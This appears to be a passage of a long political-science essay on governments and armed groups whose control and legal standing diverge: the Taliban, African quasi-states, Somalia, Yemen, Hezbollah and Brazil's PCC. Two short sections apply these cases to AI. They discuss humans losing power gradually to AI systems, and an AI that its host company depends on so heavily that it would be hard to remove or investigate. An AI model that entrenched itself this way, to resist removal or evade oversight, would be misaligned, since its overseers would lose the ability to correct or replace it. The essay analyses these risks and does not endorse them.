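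In February 2020 the United States agreed in Doha to withdraw its troops, and it cut back its air support for the Afghan army. The Taliban then set up permanent roadblocks at five points on the main roads. As government forces retreated into the cities, provincial strongmen lost the income from the roads that had kept them loyal to Kabul. The Taliban took the first border crossing in June 2021 and Kabul 54 days later. Jackson adds that merchants who could see that the Taliban were winning encouraged a quick handover.

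The Taliban could run customs because they had been doing it for years. The new customs director, Abdul Matin Saeed, told AFP (2023) that he had once managed the insurgents' toll booths from a motorbike. According to Mansfield, the new government replaced border staff, reconnected software and scales that corrupt officials had sabotaged, and punished any commander who set up a private roadblock. The government collected about $400 million in the last quarter of 2021, less than half of what the republic used to raise in the same months, but the economy had just lost the foreign aid that had paid for about 80 percent of the national budget.

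### What control brought

Aid resumed first. In December 2021 the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian work from its sanctions on the Taliban, and the UN began flying in US dollars in cash for its agencies and charities. Donors tried to keep the money away from the Taliban, but aid workers needed the Taliban's permission to travel, and the dollars helped support the currency. Like Moldova with Transnistria's gas, donors could not easily cut off the government without harming people they wanted to protect.

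The Taliban refused to attend a UN conference in Doha in February 2024, partly because the UN had also invited Afghan women's groups and other critics. They attended the next one that June, where envoys discussed practical subjects, including business and drugs. The UN met the Afghan women separately, after the talks with the Taliban had ended.

Several governments then exchanged ambassadors with Kabul. China's new ambassador presented his credentials there in September 2023, and Xi Jinping accepted those of a Taliban ambassador in January 2024. According to IANS's *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia* (2026), China, the United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan and Russia had accepted Taliban ambassadors by early November 2026. Uzbekistan, the Emirates, Qatar and most recently Belarus had followed China in sending ambassadors to Kabul. These are official embassies, unlike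 the unofficial offices most countries keep in Taiwan. Since Afghanistan's statehood is not in dispute, a government can send an ambassador there without taking a position on who lawfully governs it.

Other governments keep more distance. *Diplomatic outreach to Taliban grows, but global recognition remains elusive* (IANS, 2026) reports that Norway and Nicaragua have appointed ambassadors who live elsewhere, and that the United States and Spain run their Afghan embassies from Doha. Germany wanted to deport Afghans and could hardly do so without somebody in Kabul to receive them. In July 2025 it deported 81 and let two Taliban appointees join Afghanistan's missions in Germany. *Germany reportedly approves visas for four new Afghan diplomats* (Ariana News, 2026) says that four more would follow, but *Taliban Appoint Four More Diplomats to Germany* (Rahmati, 2026), published the same day, says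 that they were still seeking visas. German officials insist that none of this amounts to recognition.

Russia's supreme court suspended a ban on the Taliban as a terrorist organization in April 2025, and on 3 July Russia became the first state to recognize the Taliban government. Russia wanted trade and help against the Afghan branch of Islamic State, which had claimed responsibility for the 2024 massacre at a Moscow concert hall. In October 2026 the Taliban's ambassador in Moscow said that several countries might follow (Ariana News, *Afghan ambassador says several countries may follow Russia in recognizing IEA*, 2026). An ambassador would be expected to say this, and no other country appears to have recognized the government by early December.

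### What others withheld, and whether it worked

The Taliban still lack the UN seat and the roughly $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held in the United States in 2021. The US government froze the money, then moved half to a foundation in Switzerland for the benefit of the Afghan people. Families of victims of the September 11 attacks, who had won judgments against the Taliban, tried to claim the rest. In 2023 a federal judge in New York refused, because giving them the central bank's money would have meant treating the Taliban as Afghanistan's government, and only the president could decide that. Non-recognition thus kept the money from both the Taliban and their creditors. UN sanctions still restrict the travel and assets of senior leaders, and foreign banks are wary of Afghan business even where the US Treasury permits it.

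None of this pressure appears to have improved the position of women. On 23 March 2022 the Taliban called off the reopening of girls' secondary schools on the morning it was due. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes that this was badly timed, because the Taliban's foreign minister was due to speak at a diplomatic forum in Doha and donors were about to pledge aid. That December the Taliban barred women from universities and from most jobs with charities. In 2024 they issued a public morality law restricting women's voices in public, and closed training courses for midwives and nurses. Five days after Russia recognized them in 2025, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for their supreme leader and chief justice for persecuting women and girls.

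The Washington Institute's *Five Years of Taliban Diplomacy* concludes that the Taliban have learned they can win large rewards abroad without conceding on rights or security. Loyn (2024) similarly argues in *Taliban Rule in Afghanistan* that they have no incentive to change while donors pay for just enough aid to keep people alive. These incentives are only part of the explanation, because the Taliban still did not give way when the United States ended most of its aid in 2025. Years earlier, a senior Taliban figure had told Jackson that the leaders feared some commanders would leave if they had to accept girls' education. The leaders probably valued keeping those commanders more than having an embassy in Europe.

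The Taliban have bargained over things that matter less to them. In 2025 they freed several American prisoners, and Washington lifted the bounties on three of their leaders. Conditions on women's rights have held back recognition more than they have changed Taliban policy. Hürriyet Daily News' *Five years on, Taliban broadens diplomatic ties* reports that concern for women limits formal recognition, while trade, security and migration bring governments to Kabul anyway.

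### The diplomats who stayed

When the republic fell, most of its diplomats abroad stayed at their posts. In September 2021 the Taliban asked the UN to accept their envoy, but the UN's Credentials Committee has repeatedly postponed a decision. The republic's ambassador left that December, and a colleague, Naseer Ahmad Faiq, took charge of the mission. He criticized the Taliban in the Security Council while representing a state whose government no longer existed.

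The same thing happened in the late 1990s. The Taliban held most of Afghanistan, but only Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates recognized them, and the government they had driven from Kabul kept the UN seat. That government still had an army in the north, which helped the United States take Kabul in the 2001 invasion. Faiq and his colleagues, by contrast, have no army or territory.

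They also ran short of money. Kabul no longer funded the embassies, which relied largely on fees for passports and visas. In July 2024 the Taliban announced that they would not honor documents from 14 missions, mostly in Europe, so Afghans abroad had little reason to pay those missions for passports. Britain had the London embassy close that September. The staff of the Bonn consulate resigned in 2025 rather than work with the Taliban's appointee. The diplomats could keep the UN seat because other governments controlled access to it, but they could not go on providing services that depended on officials in Kabul.

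### Why Africa's weak states survived

In 1982 Robert Jackson and Carl Rosberg tried to explain a similar gap between legal standing and control. The previous year, the governments of Angola, Chad, Ethiopia and Uganda had lacked a monopoly of force in their own territory, so these countries were hardly states by the sociologist Max Weber's definition. Yet since independence, no state in sub-Saharan Africa had broken up or lost land to a neighbor against its government's wishes.

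*Why Africa's Weak States Persist* (Jackson and Rosberg, 1982) distinguishes two kinds of statehood. Empirical statehood is the ability to govern, with a stable population and a government that can enforce its orders. Juridical statehood is the legal right to a territory and to independence, which only other states can confer. European rulers had generally won control before they gained legal standing, but the colonial powers in Africa left behind territories that already had legal standing, and many of the new governments never gained full control of them. South Africa's black "homelands", such as the Transkei, governed about as effectively as some recognized states, but only South Africa recognized them. Lesotho, by contrast, a former British territory surrounded by South Africa, was a full member of the UN.

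Four things kept Africa's legal borders in place. African nationalists had won freedom within colonial borders, so they regarded those borders as legitimate. Almost every government feared its own separatists, so it had reason not to support separatists elsewhere. Membership of the UN and the Organization of African Unity confirmed each state's rights. And outside powers rarely intervened unless the recognized government asked them to.

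Jackson and Rosberg also saw harm in these rules. They protected corrupt governments like that of Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire, because foreign aid kept arriving and donors had no right to control how he spent it. Jackson later used the term "quasi-states" for countries whose legal independence exceeded their ability to govern.

The argument has held up well. Eritrea and South Sudan have since become independent, but both had the agreement of the government they were leaving. However, the argument explains the survival of states better than the survival of governments. Rebels overthrew Mobutu in 1997, and Zaire kept its borders and its UN seat under a new name. Afghanistan has also remained a UN member through several changes of regime since it joined in 1946.

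### Somalia and Yemen

Somalia had no government for most of the 1990s, but it remained a state. In 2000 a conference in neighboring Djibouti chose a transitional government, which took Somalia's seat at the UN while controlling little more than parts of Mogadishu. Its successor was formed in Kenya and could not enter the capital until Ethiopian troops captured the city in 2006. African Union soldiers have helped protect Somalia's governments since 2007.

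Legal standing made this possible, because a recognized government can lawfully invite a foreign army in. Somaliland had neither this advantage nor the others that legal standing has brought Somalia. In December 2023 Somalia's creditors agreed to cancel about $4.5 billion of its debt. Two years later, when the UN Security Council discussed Israel's recognition of Somaliland, Somalia was a member of the Council and about to begin the second year of its term.

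Yemen's recognized government lost the capital, Sanaa, to the Houthi movement in 2014. President Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi fled to Saudi Arabia, which began bombing the Houthis in March 2015 at his request. The Security Council then banned arms sales to the Houthis but not to him. The Houthis still came to govern most of the population, while Hadi and his successors spent much of their time in Riyadh.

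Legal recognition gave Yemen's government some real power over banking. The government moved the central bank to Aden in 2016, and foreign banks and lenders dealt with it there. In 2024 the Aden bank tried to force commercial banks to leave Sanaa by revoking the licenses of those that stayed. The Houthis threatened Saudi Arabia, the government's patron, and the government withdrew the measure within weeks. Recognition let the government threaten the Houthis' access to the world's financial system, but it could not carry out the threat once Saudi Arabia was at risk.

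The government nearly lost the south as well. In December 2025 the Southern Transitional Council, a separatist group with seats in the government and support from the Emirates, seized most of the oil-rich east. Saudi aircraft and Saudi-backed troops drove it back in January 2026, and some of its leaders announced that the council was dissolving. The recognized government ended up with more territory than it had held in years, mainly because Saudi Arabia had fought on its behalf, but the Houthis still held Sanaa.

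### Formal authority over an AI

Governments deal with the Taliban because nobody else can guard Afghanistan's borders or accept deported Afghans. People might deal with an AI for the same reason if it ran something they needed, such as a payment system, and nobody else could run it. But the Taliban had already defeated everyone in a position to remove them, while an AI's host can normally switch it off.

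People could also end up in the position of Afghanistan's old diplomats. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humans could lose control without any AI seizing it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them for work, taxes and cooperation. If AI replaced these, officials could keep their titles while AI systems made the important decisions. Humanity would have no outside protector to restore some of its power, as Saudi Arabia did for Yemen's government.

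In November 2026, AI leaders argued about deliberately handing over such power. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decisions to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI defended keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its models not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favored surrendering free will, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. The distinction is clear for a single car, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when people delegate thousands of such tasks, each for a good reason.

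## Hezbollah: an armed power inside a recognized state

When the Houthis took Yemen's capital, foreign banks and most governments kept dealing with the government the Houthis had driven out. Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed movement that draws its support from Lebanon's Shia Muslims, was also strong enough to overthrow a government, but it left Lebanon's in place. The Lebanese state has a UN seat, embassies, a central bank and an international airport. Hezbollah could use much of this through its ministers and allies, whereas a state of its own would have had none of it.

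Hezbollah is a hybrid actor, an organization that holds office in a state while keeping an armed force the state does not command. Some of Iraq's militias are similar, since the Iraqi government pays their wages but does not fully control them. In *How Hezbollah holds sway over the Lebanese state*, Khatib (2021) argues that Hezbollah had no interest in taking power by force, because its ideal was power without responsibility.

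### An army, a party and a lender

Iran's Revolutionary Guards helped found Hezbollah after Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982. When the Lebanese civil war ended in 1990, the other large militias had to disarm. The New Republic's *Armed and Dangerous* explains that Hezbollah kept its weapons because Israel still occupied the south and Lebanon's other communities accepted the group as a resistance force. Israel withdrew in 2000, but Hezbollah stayed armed. Before the war of 2024, most outside estimates put its strength at tens of thousands of fighters and more than 100,000 rockets and missiles.

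Hezbollah's party has sat in parliament since 1992 and in most cabinets since 2005. Its charities run schools, hospitals and a construction company. Its credit association, al-Qard al-Hassan, has no banking license but makes interest-free loans secured by gold or a guarantor. When Lebanon's banks froze deposits in 2019, it kept lending and gained customers. These parts support one another. A fighter's family can count on a pension and a clinic, families who use the clinics vote for the party, and the party's ministers have protected the weapons.

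Iran provides most of Hezbollah's funding. Hassan Nasrallah, who led Hezbollah from 1992 to 2024, said in 2016 that its budget, wages and rockets all came from Iran. The US Treasury estimated this support at about $700 million a year in 2018, and one of its officials said in November 2025 that Iran had sent about $1 billion that year. Outsiders cannot check either figure, and the Treasury uses them to argue for sanctions. Most of the heavier weapons came through Syria. Hezbollah had both a patron and a host state, unlike Transnistria and Northern Cyprus, which have only a patron.

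### How eleven ministers make a veto

Lebanon divides its highest offices among its religious communities. The president is a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia. Nabih Berri, who leads Hezbollah's Shia ally Amal, has been speaker since 1992.

The cabinet needs the votes of two-thirds of its members for major decisions, and it falls if more than a third of them resign. In a cabinet of 30, 11 ministers can therefore bring down the government by resigning. They can also block a major decision by voting against it, since the remaining 19 are one short of two-thirds.

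Shia parties also have an informal veto. The constitution's preamble denies legitimacy to any authority that violates coexistence between the communities, and Hezbollah interprets this to mean that no government can rule without Shia ministers. All five Shia ministers resigned in November 2006. Prime Minister Fouad Siniora kept governing without them, but Berri refused to convene parliament, and the presidency fell vacant in November 2007.

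### Six days in May 2008

On 6 May 2008, Siniora's government made two decisions against Hezbollah's military apparatus. It reassigned the head of security at Beirut airport, whom Hezbollah's opponents accused of letting the movement watch a runway with its own cameras. It also challenged the legality of Hezbollah's private telephone network, which had kept the movement's orders secret from Israel during the 2006 war.

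Crisis Group's *Lebanon* (2008) describes what followed. A general strike by a friendly union on 7 May attracted little support, so Hezbollah and its allies blocked the main roads and closed the airport. The next day Nasrallah declared that his movement would use its weapons to defend them, although he had always promised not to use them against other Lebanese. Hezbollah and Amal fighters then took West Beirut, where the government has its headquarters, in less than twelve hours. They handed some neighborhoods to the army, which had stayed neutral because its soldiers come from every community and its commanders feared it would split. On 14 May the government withdrew both decisions. Estimates of the dead range from about 70 to 110.

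Salem (2008), in *Hizbollah Attempts a Coup d'État*, saw the operation as an attempt to seize power. Crisis Group thought Hezbollah wanted only to protect its weapons, which fits Hezbollah's actions better, since it surrounded the government but did not remove it. The year before, an opposition official had told Crisis Group that if his side took power by force, "we would have every other community against us". Hezbollah was better off with a cabinet that foreign governments recognized and that would sign the reversal itself.

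A week later, at talks in Qatar, the Lebanese parties agreed on a new president and a new cabinet. The opposition got 11 ministers, enough to veto government decisions (Dakiki, 2008, *At last, Lebanese factions reach agreement*). In January 2011 eleven ministers resigned in a dispute over the international tribunal investigating the murder of Saad Hariri's father. Their resignations brought down Hariri's government, and this time Hezbollah did not have to use force.

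### What Lebanon provided

Khatib traces Hezbollah's influence through public contracts, the land border, the port of Beirut and the security agencies. From 2021 to early 2025, Hezbollah's nominee ran the ministry responsible for ports and the airport. Its supporters could also move dollars through Lebanese banks, at some risk to the banks. In 2011 the US Treasury accused the Lebanese Canadian Bank of laundering money for a network with ties to Hezbollah, and the bank soon had to sell itself to a competitor.

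Sharing power in a recognized state also gave Hezbollah diplomatic cover. In 2013 the European Union put only Hezbollah's "military wing" on its terrorist list, partly so that European diplomats could keep working with Lebanese cabinets. From 2008, several Lebanese cabinets endorsed the "resistance" alongside the army in their policy statements, which made keeping Hezbollah armed look like government policy.

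Hezbollah could choose whom to look after. The Lebanese state defaulted on its foreign debt in 2020 and its currency lost most of its value, but Hezbollah went on paying many of its own people in dollars. Hezbollah's ministers had little reason to change this arrangement, and Khatib notes in her Chatham House paper that they talked about reform but did not try to carry it out.

### What the arrangement cost

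Lebanon as a whole suffered when Israel retaliated against Hezbollah. In July 2006 Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid without consulting the cabinet. Israel's response killed more than 1,000 people in Lebanon and hit the airport, roads and bridges. In October 2023, a day after Hamas attacked Israel, Hezbollah opened fire in support, again without asking the cabinet. The World Bank later estimated that the conflict cost Lebanon $14 billion. A third war began in March 2026. By mid-April Israel's attacks had killed more than 2,100 people, and over 1.2 million had fled their homes, according to Lebanese figures cited in *Lebanon's Hezbollah Showdown Moves From the Cabinet to the Street* (Cruise, 2026). Each war gave other Lebanese a stronger reason to want Hezbollah disarmed.

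Hezbollah also depended on partners who could leave. Its alliance with Michel Aoun's Christian party, formed in 2006, let it present itself as more than a Shia militia. Crisis Group predicted in 2008 that Aoun would find the alliance harder and harder to justify. The alliance lasted much longer than this prediction suggested and helped make Aoun president in 2016, but by 2024 his party was openly criticizing Hezbollah's decision to join the war.

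### State within a state, partner or arm of Iran

This is Beirut's *No-State Zones in Lebanon* calls southern Lebanon a state within a state, where Hezbollah controlled security, courts, welfare and even the economy. That is a fair description of some southern villages, but it does not explain why Hezbollah put so much effort into cabinet seats, which it would not have needed if it had replaced the state.

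Khatib, quoted in Arab News' *How Hezbollah has permeated the Lebanese state* (2021), instead calls Hezbollah "a product of the political system in Lebanon". An article in International Policy Digest similarly describes it as part of a postwar order of sectarian power-sharing and patronage that other parties also built and profited from. On this view, Hezbollah is one partner in a weak state, though the only one with an army, and removing it would not by itself make the state strong.

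Others see Hezbollah as an arm of Iran. AlMarzooqi's *Lebanon held hostage* treats Hezbollah's influence and Iran's as practically the same. Hezbollah's wars are good evidence for this view. It sent thousands of fighters to save Iran's Syrian ally, Bashar al-Assad, and attacked Israel in March 2026 to avenge Iran's supreme leader, whom American and Israeli strikes had killed. But it stayed out of the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, perhaps because it was too weak to join.

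None of the three descriptions covers everything Hezbollah does. Iran's interests seem to have mattered most when Hezbollah decided whether to go to war. Its disputes over ministers, judges and telephone lines had local causes, and it needed Lebanese partners to win them.

### How Hezbollah lost its veto

In September 2024 Israel detonated explosives hidden in thousands of Hezbollah's pagers and radios, and then killed Nasrallah and much of the military leadership. A ceasefire on 27 November required Hezbollah to withdraw its forces north of the Litani River, up to 30 kilometers from the border. Eleven days later Syrian rebels overthrew Assad. Nasrallah's successor, Naim Qassem, soon admitted that Hezbollah had lost its supply route through Syria.

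In January 2025 parliament elected the army commander, Joseph Aoun, as president, after more than two years without one. (He is not related to Michel Aoun.) The new prime minister, Nawaf Salam, formed a cabinet of 24. Blocking a major decision took nine ministers, and Hezbollah and Amal had named only four.

In August 2025 the cabinet decided to restrict weapons to six official forces by the end of the year, and Hezbollah did not have the votes to block it. The Shia ministers walked out, but the decision stood. A Hezbollah minister argued the following month that no decision taken without Shia ministers could be valid, but the government went ahead. On 2 March 2026, the day Hezbollah fired on Israel, the cabinet banned all of the group's military and security activities. Cruise points out that Hezbollah, by entering the war, had given the government the political cover it needed.

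### How far disarmament has gone

The main claim of progress is the Lebanese army's announcement on 8 January 2026 that it had completed the first phase of its plan, a state monopoly on arms between the Litani and the Israeli border. The office of Israel's prime minister called this progress "far from sufficient". In August an Israeli military source said that troops had found Hezbollah structures above and below ground around Bint Jbeil, a town inside the area the Lebanese army had declared finished, according to Naharnet's *Israeli army says prefers 'political course' that leads to disarming Hezbollah* (2026). Both sides have an interest in what they report, since the Lebanese army wants foreign aid and an Israeli withdrawal, while Israel wants grounds for staying. The structures may also have been out of use by January, but the war in March showed that Hezbollah had kept enough weapons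 to fight.

The second phase was supposed to cover roughly the next 40 kilometers, up to the Awali River. Hezbollah had not obstructed the first phase, but it refused to cooperate with this one. In June 2026 Lebanon, Israel and the United States signed a framework under which the Lebanese army takes over one zone at a time and Israeli forces pull back as disarmament is verified. Two days later Israel blew up a large tunnel in the south (Al-Monitor, *Israel detonates tunnel, strikes south Lebanon*, 2026). By August Lebanon and Israel had only a shortlist of countries that might send troops to verify disarmament (Gebeily, *Lebanon, Israel agree shortlist of countries that could send troops*, 2026). The UN peacekeepers in the south, who could have provided a more neutral account, are due to end their mission on 31 December.

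Israel still holds about 6 percent of Lebanon and will not leave until Hezbollah disarms, which Hezbollah refuses to do while Israel stays. The Lebanese army is unlikely to break this deadlock by force. It has fewer than 80,000 personnel, paid about 30 percent of what they earned before 2019, and it warns of civil war when pressed to use force (L'Orient-Le Jour, *L’armée libanaise peut-elle réellement désarmer le Hezbollah ?*, 2026).

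In October 2026 the authorities stopped a truck carrying about half a tonne of explosives, which Qassem acknowledged were Hezbollah's. On 1 December the cabinet referred the case to the Judicial Council, a state security court whose verdicts nobody can appeal. Hezbollah's two ministers walked out and its supporters blocked roads. By the fourth day security agencies had detained 17 people they accused of throwing hand grenades, and Hezbollah was warning of "surprises", as Houssari (2026) reported in *Hezbollah warns of ‘surprises’ as clashes with Lebanese army continue*.

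In 2008 Amal fought beside Hezbollah, and the government gave in within days. This time Berri did not call his supporters into the streets and said Amal's ministers would stay in the government, according to Naharnet's *Berri rejects street escalation, vows Amal ministers will not quit* (2026). Cruise sees a rift between the two Shia parties. Libnanews' *Dahr el-Baïdar* (2026) describes a tactical disagreement that does not amount to a break, which is the safer reading after less than a week. Salam refused to lift the March ban, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanese PM Calls Hezbollah Protesters’ Insult to Taif Agreement ‘High Treason’* (2026).

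### An AI that its host would struggle to remove

An AI could become hard to remove without weapons if a company or ministry relied on it for so much work that switching it off would damage the host. Anthropic may be approaching this position with its own models. After eleven weeks of research at the company, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, the pace without AI's extra help would fall from 2 times the old rate to about 1.2 times, a loss of 40 percent. This calculation is rough, since METR considers any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

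A company can depend heavily on a model that does exactly what its staff want, so dependence is not evidence of disloyalty. METR's figures do not measure whether a model has aims of its own. Hezbollah could defy the Lebanese government because it had its own commanders, money and weapons.

Dependence makes it harder to act on a suspicion. Lebanese governments left Hezbollah's telephone network alone for years because they feared the consequences of interfering with it. A company that stood to lose 40 percent of its research speed might put off investigating its AI model for a similar reason. But the company could act more easily than Lebanon could if it kept another model and enough skilled staff ready to take over the work.

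## The PCC in Brazil: governing people without claiming territory

The Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), or First Command of the Capital, sets rules for most prisoners in São Paulo, Brazil's most populous state, and for many people in the poor districts around its cities. It claims no territory and has no party or ministers, unlike Hezbollah, which protected its weapons from inside the Lebanese cabinet. The Taliban built courts to replace the government, whereas the PCC leaves the Brazilian government in place and depends on its prison system.

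### From a massacre to a prison government

In October 1992, military police killed 111 prisoners after a riot at Carandiru prison in the city of São Paulo. The state moved some survivors to a harsher prison, where they founded the PCC the following year. Its statute called on prisoners to stay united to prevent another such massacre.

Lessing and Denyer Willis (2019), in *Legitimacy in Criminal Governance*, describe how the PCC took over. It killed its rivals, then banned rape, theft, crack use and unauthorized violence among inmates. It gave food, medicine and soap to the poorest and bargained with the authorities over family visits. Officials tried to weaken it by moving its leaders to other prisons, but this helped it spread across the state and beyond. By 2018 it had about 29,000 initiated members and controlled more than 135 prisons in São Paulo alone.

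In 2002 Marcos Camacho, known as Marcola, ousted the PCC's founders, who by his account were having 80 or 90 inmates killed every year. Members then began to rotate through posts such as bookkeeper and disciplinarian, and to discuss decisions at every level. Marcola, who has been in prison since 1999, testified that his leadership ended once he had shared out the power, though as a prisoner he had reason to play down his role.

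### Credit, suspensions and hearings

A São Paulo official gave Denyer Willis files and notebook pages that police had seized from two PCC members in 2012. They cover about a year in the interior of the state, away from the capital, so they may not be typical of the whole organization.

In five months, the PCC supplied about 500 dealers in 89 towns with 550 kilograms of crack and 90 of powder cocaine on credit. It bought crack at 6,500 reais a kilogram and charged dealers 8,500, so it broke even if 23.5 percent of the debt went unpaid. Lessing and Denyer Willis estimate that between 14 and 27 percent did, which suggests that the business usually made money. The ledgers record no payments to an owner. Apart from drugs, the PCC spent the most on vans and buses that took families to visit distant prisons, about 85,000 reais a month (some $45,500 at the time), and it also spent about $500 on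 Easter eggs for children.

The PCC needed a way to make the criminals it lent to repay their debts. It suspended a member with an overdue debt for 15 days and expelled him if he still didn't pay. A second suspension lasted 90 days, and a third offense meant automatic expulsion. Of the 203 punishments in the records, only one, an execution, was violent. Other violent punishments may have gone unrecorded, but Lessing and Denyer Willis doubt that many did, because the lists of bad debts noted when a debtor had been killed.

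Even a short suspension harms a member because it stays on his record. PCC officials in other states can look up his past punishments, and an imprisoned leader told Lessing that new arrivals disclose their punishments themselves because hiding one makes matters worse. Lessing and Denyer Willis compare the effect to a low credit score. Of 63 people the PCC expelled over debts, 27 had fled their hometowns.

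Serious cases go to a hearing, where imprisoned leaders act as a jury and listen to witnesses, victims and sometimes a kind of defense counsel. People who aren't involved in crime also bring disputes to these hearings. Accusers who fail to prove their case can be punished, which discourages false charges. The sociologist Gabriel Feltran described the trial of a man accused of embezzling from a local drug business. He defended himself well, but an earlier 30-day suspension counted against him, and the jury sentenced him to a beating. A relative said the man was so disgraced that he could never work with other criminals again.

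Lessing and Denyer Willis think members comply largely because they consider the system fair. Other specialists put more weight on fear, and account books don't show what members believed. The two explanations are hard to separate because mild punishments can be enough when everyone knows the organization can kill.

### Why people outside prison obey

Dealers on the street obey the PCC partly because they expect to go to prison. In 2016 São Paulo held more than 237,000 prisoners, or about 530 for every 100,000 residents. A dealer who cheats the PCC may be out of its reach today, but if the police arrest him, he will probably go to a prison the PCC controls.

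By arresting more dealers, the state makes the PCC's threats more effective, as a rough calculation shows. The typical dealer took 500 grams of crack and owed 4,250 reais. Suppose he would pay only to avoid being punished in prison as a known defaulter. If he has a one in ten chance of going to prison, he will pay only if the punishment would be at least as bad for him as losing 42,500 reais. If the chance is one in two, the punishment only has to be as bad as losing 8,500 reais.

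*Governance and Prison Gangs* (Skarbek, 2011) had already described this mechanism in Los Angeles. The Mexican Mafia, a prison gang, can extort drug dealers on the street because it has substantial control over inmates in the county jails. Since it takes a share of the dealers' income, it has a reason to keep their business going, so it enforces deals and protects property among Hispanic street gangs. American prison gangs divide along racial lines, which limits how many people each can govern, whereas the PCC recruits across those lines and can govern a whole state.

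Some criminal groups do this without a prison. In *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), the sociologist Diego Gambetta argued that mafias are businesses that sell protection. A cattle dealer and a butcher who trust neither each other nor the courts can both pay a mafioso to guarantee their deal. The mafioso profits from their distrust, so he doesn't want it to disappear. His customers can't always refuse the service. The PCC also guarantees deals and settles disputes, but it makes its money mainly from drugs and members' dues.

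### Did the PCC reduce São Paulo's murders?

São Paulo's homicide rate fell by about 75 percent after the turn of the century, while the PCC was extending its rules to the city's poor districts. The PCC banned killings that its hearings had not approved, which made one murder less likely to lead to another. Researchers in these districts heard residents say that killing was no longer allowed. The economist Ciro Biderman and colleagues compared the change in homicides in neighborhoods the PCC had entered with the change in other neighborhoods, and found that the group's arrival reduced killings.

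The state government credits its police instead. Other researchers point to Brazil's stricter gun law of 2003, earlier closing times for bars and a shrinking share of young men in the population. Several of these explanations could be true at once. Biderman's comparison is good evidence that the PCC prevented some murders, but it can't show how much of the statewide fall the PCC caused.

In 2012 the PCC and the police began killing each other again, and murders rose. This suggests the peace depended on restraint by both sides. It also depended on the absence of a rival. The PCC's alliance with the Comando Vermelho, Rio de Janeiro's main criminal faction, collapsed in 2016, and the fighting that followed killed hundreds of people in prisons and on the streets elsewhere in Brazil.

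### Four days in May 2006

In May 2006 the state moved several hundred PCC prisoners to a remote high-security prison. The PCC responded with attacks on police, buses and banks, while inmates rioted in more than 90 prisons. São Paulo came to a standstill for four days. Gunfire killed around 500 people in the state in little more than a week. Dozens were police and prison officers, but most were civilians, and human rights groups blame police reprisals for many of the deaths.

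The attacks ended after officials met Marcola. The state government denied making a deal, but Lessing and Denyer Willis infer from the relative calm afterward that the two sides reached an unspoken understanding. In August the PCC kidnapped a television reporter and forced the network Globo to broadcast a statement about prison conditions. Like Hezbollah in Beirut two years later, the PCC used force to change the government's behavior and did not try to replace it.

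### Gang rule where the state is present

*Criminal Governance in Latin America* (Uribe, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) gives the best estimate of how common such rule is. It uses nationally representative surveys in 18 countries and checks the answers against qualitative studies. Fourteen percent of respondents said that local criminal groups provided order or reduced crime, which corresponds to 77 million to 101 million people. A more conservative estimate is 67 million to 90 million. The true number may well be higher, because some respondents were probably afraid to answer honestly and the figure leaves out people whose local gang imposes rules but brings no order.

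Uribe and colleagues found that reports of gang rule were, if anything, more common where the state was more present, although one would expect gangs to govern where it is missing. Lessing observes in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2022) that the state is never entirely absent from the places gangs govern. In other work, Lessing describes residents who pay taxes, vote and call the police about problems the gang doesn't handle.

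A survey correlation can't show whether the state's presence causes gang rule. Christopher Blattman, Gustavo Duncan, Lessing and Santiago Tobón tested this in Medellín, Colombia's second city, where hundreds of neighborhood gangs settle disputes and tax local businesses. In 1987 the city redrew its internal borders, which left some blocks closer to the police and other offices that served them and others farther away. The blocks on either side of a new border were otherwise much alike. Three decades later, Blattman and colleagues surveyed residents about who dealt with local crimes and disputes. Gangs governed more in the blocks closer to the state's offices, mainly in neighborhoods where drug sales were profitable. Gang leaders had said in interviews that they keep order so that residents stay loyal and the police have less reason to come near the drug trade.

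The same researchers also ran an experiment with the city government. In 40 neighborhoods chosen at random from 80, the city put about ten times as many civilian staff on the streets for two years to offer services and settle disputes. The researchers found no clear fall in gang rule. Where the city had been weakest, the program also failed to improve residents' opinion of the city, mainly because the city didn't deliver what its staff had promised. These results come from one city, but they suggest that more offices and street workers are not enough to displace a gang that has drug profits to protect. They don't mean that gangs would fade if the state withdrew.

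### Why the PCC doesn't want a state

The PCC has little use for recognition. The Brazilian state runs the schools and clinics in the districts where the PCC settles disputes, and it feeds and houses the prisoners the PCC governs. If the PCC proclaimed a government, residents could expect it to provide these services. Recognition also helps protect a state's territory from conquest, but the PCC claims no territory.

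Open rule would also make the PCC easier to attack. Police can enter São Paulo's poor districts freely, and they mostly don't challenge the PCC's authority there. The Comando Vermelho, by contrast, holds parts of Rio with armed men and has lost members and territory to police operations for decades. In October 2025, about 120 people died when police raided two of its strongholds. The PCC's members can stay anonymous, and most of its senior leaders are already in prison.

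### The terrorist designation

The United States nevertheless treats the PCC as more than an ordinary gang. At the end of May 2026 it placed the PCC and the Comando Vermelho under terrorism sanctions, and on 5 June the State Department's *Foreign Terrorist Organization Designation of Primeiro Comando da Capital and Comando Vermelho* (2026) took effect. The US Treasury had already blocked the PCC's assets under a counter-narcotics program, according to Clifford Chance's *Designation of CV and PCC* (2026). But the terrorist label makes knowingly supporting the group a serious crime under American law, which increases the risk for banks and companies whose customers may have ties to it.

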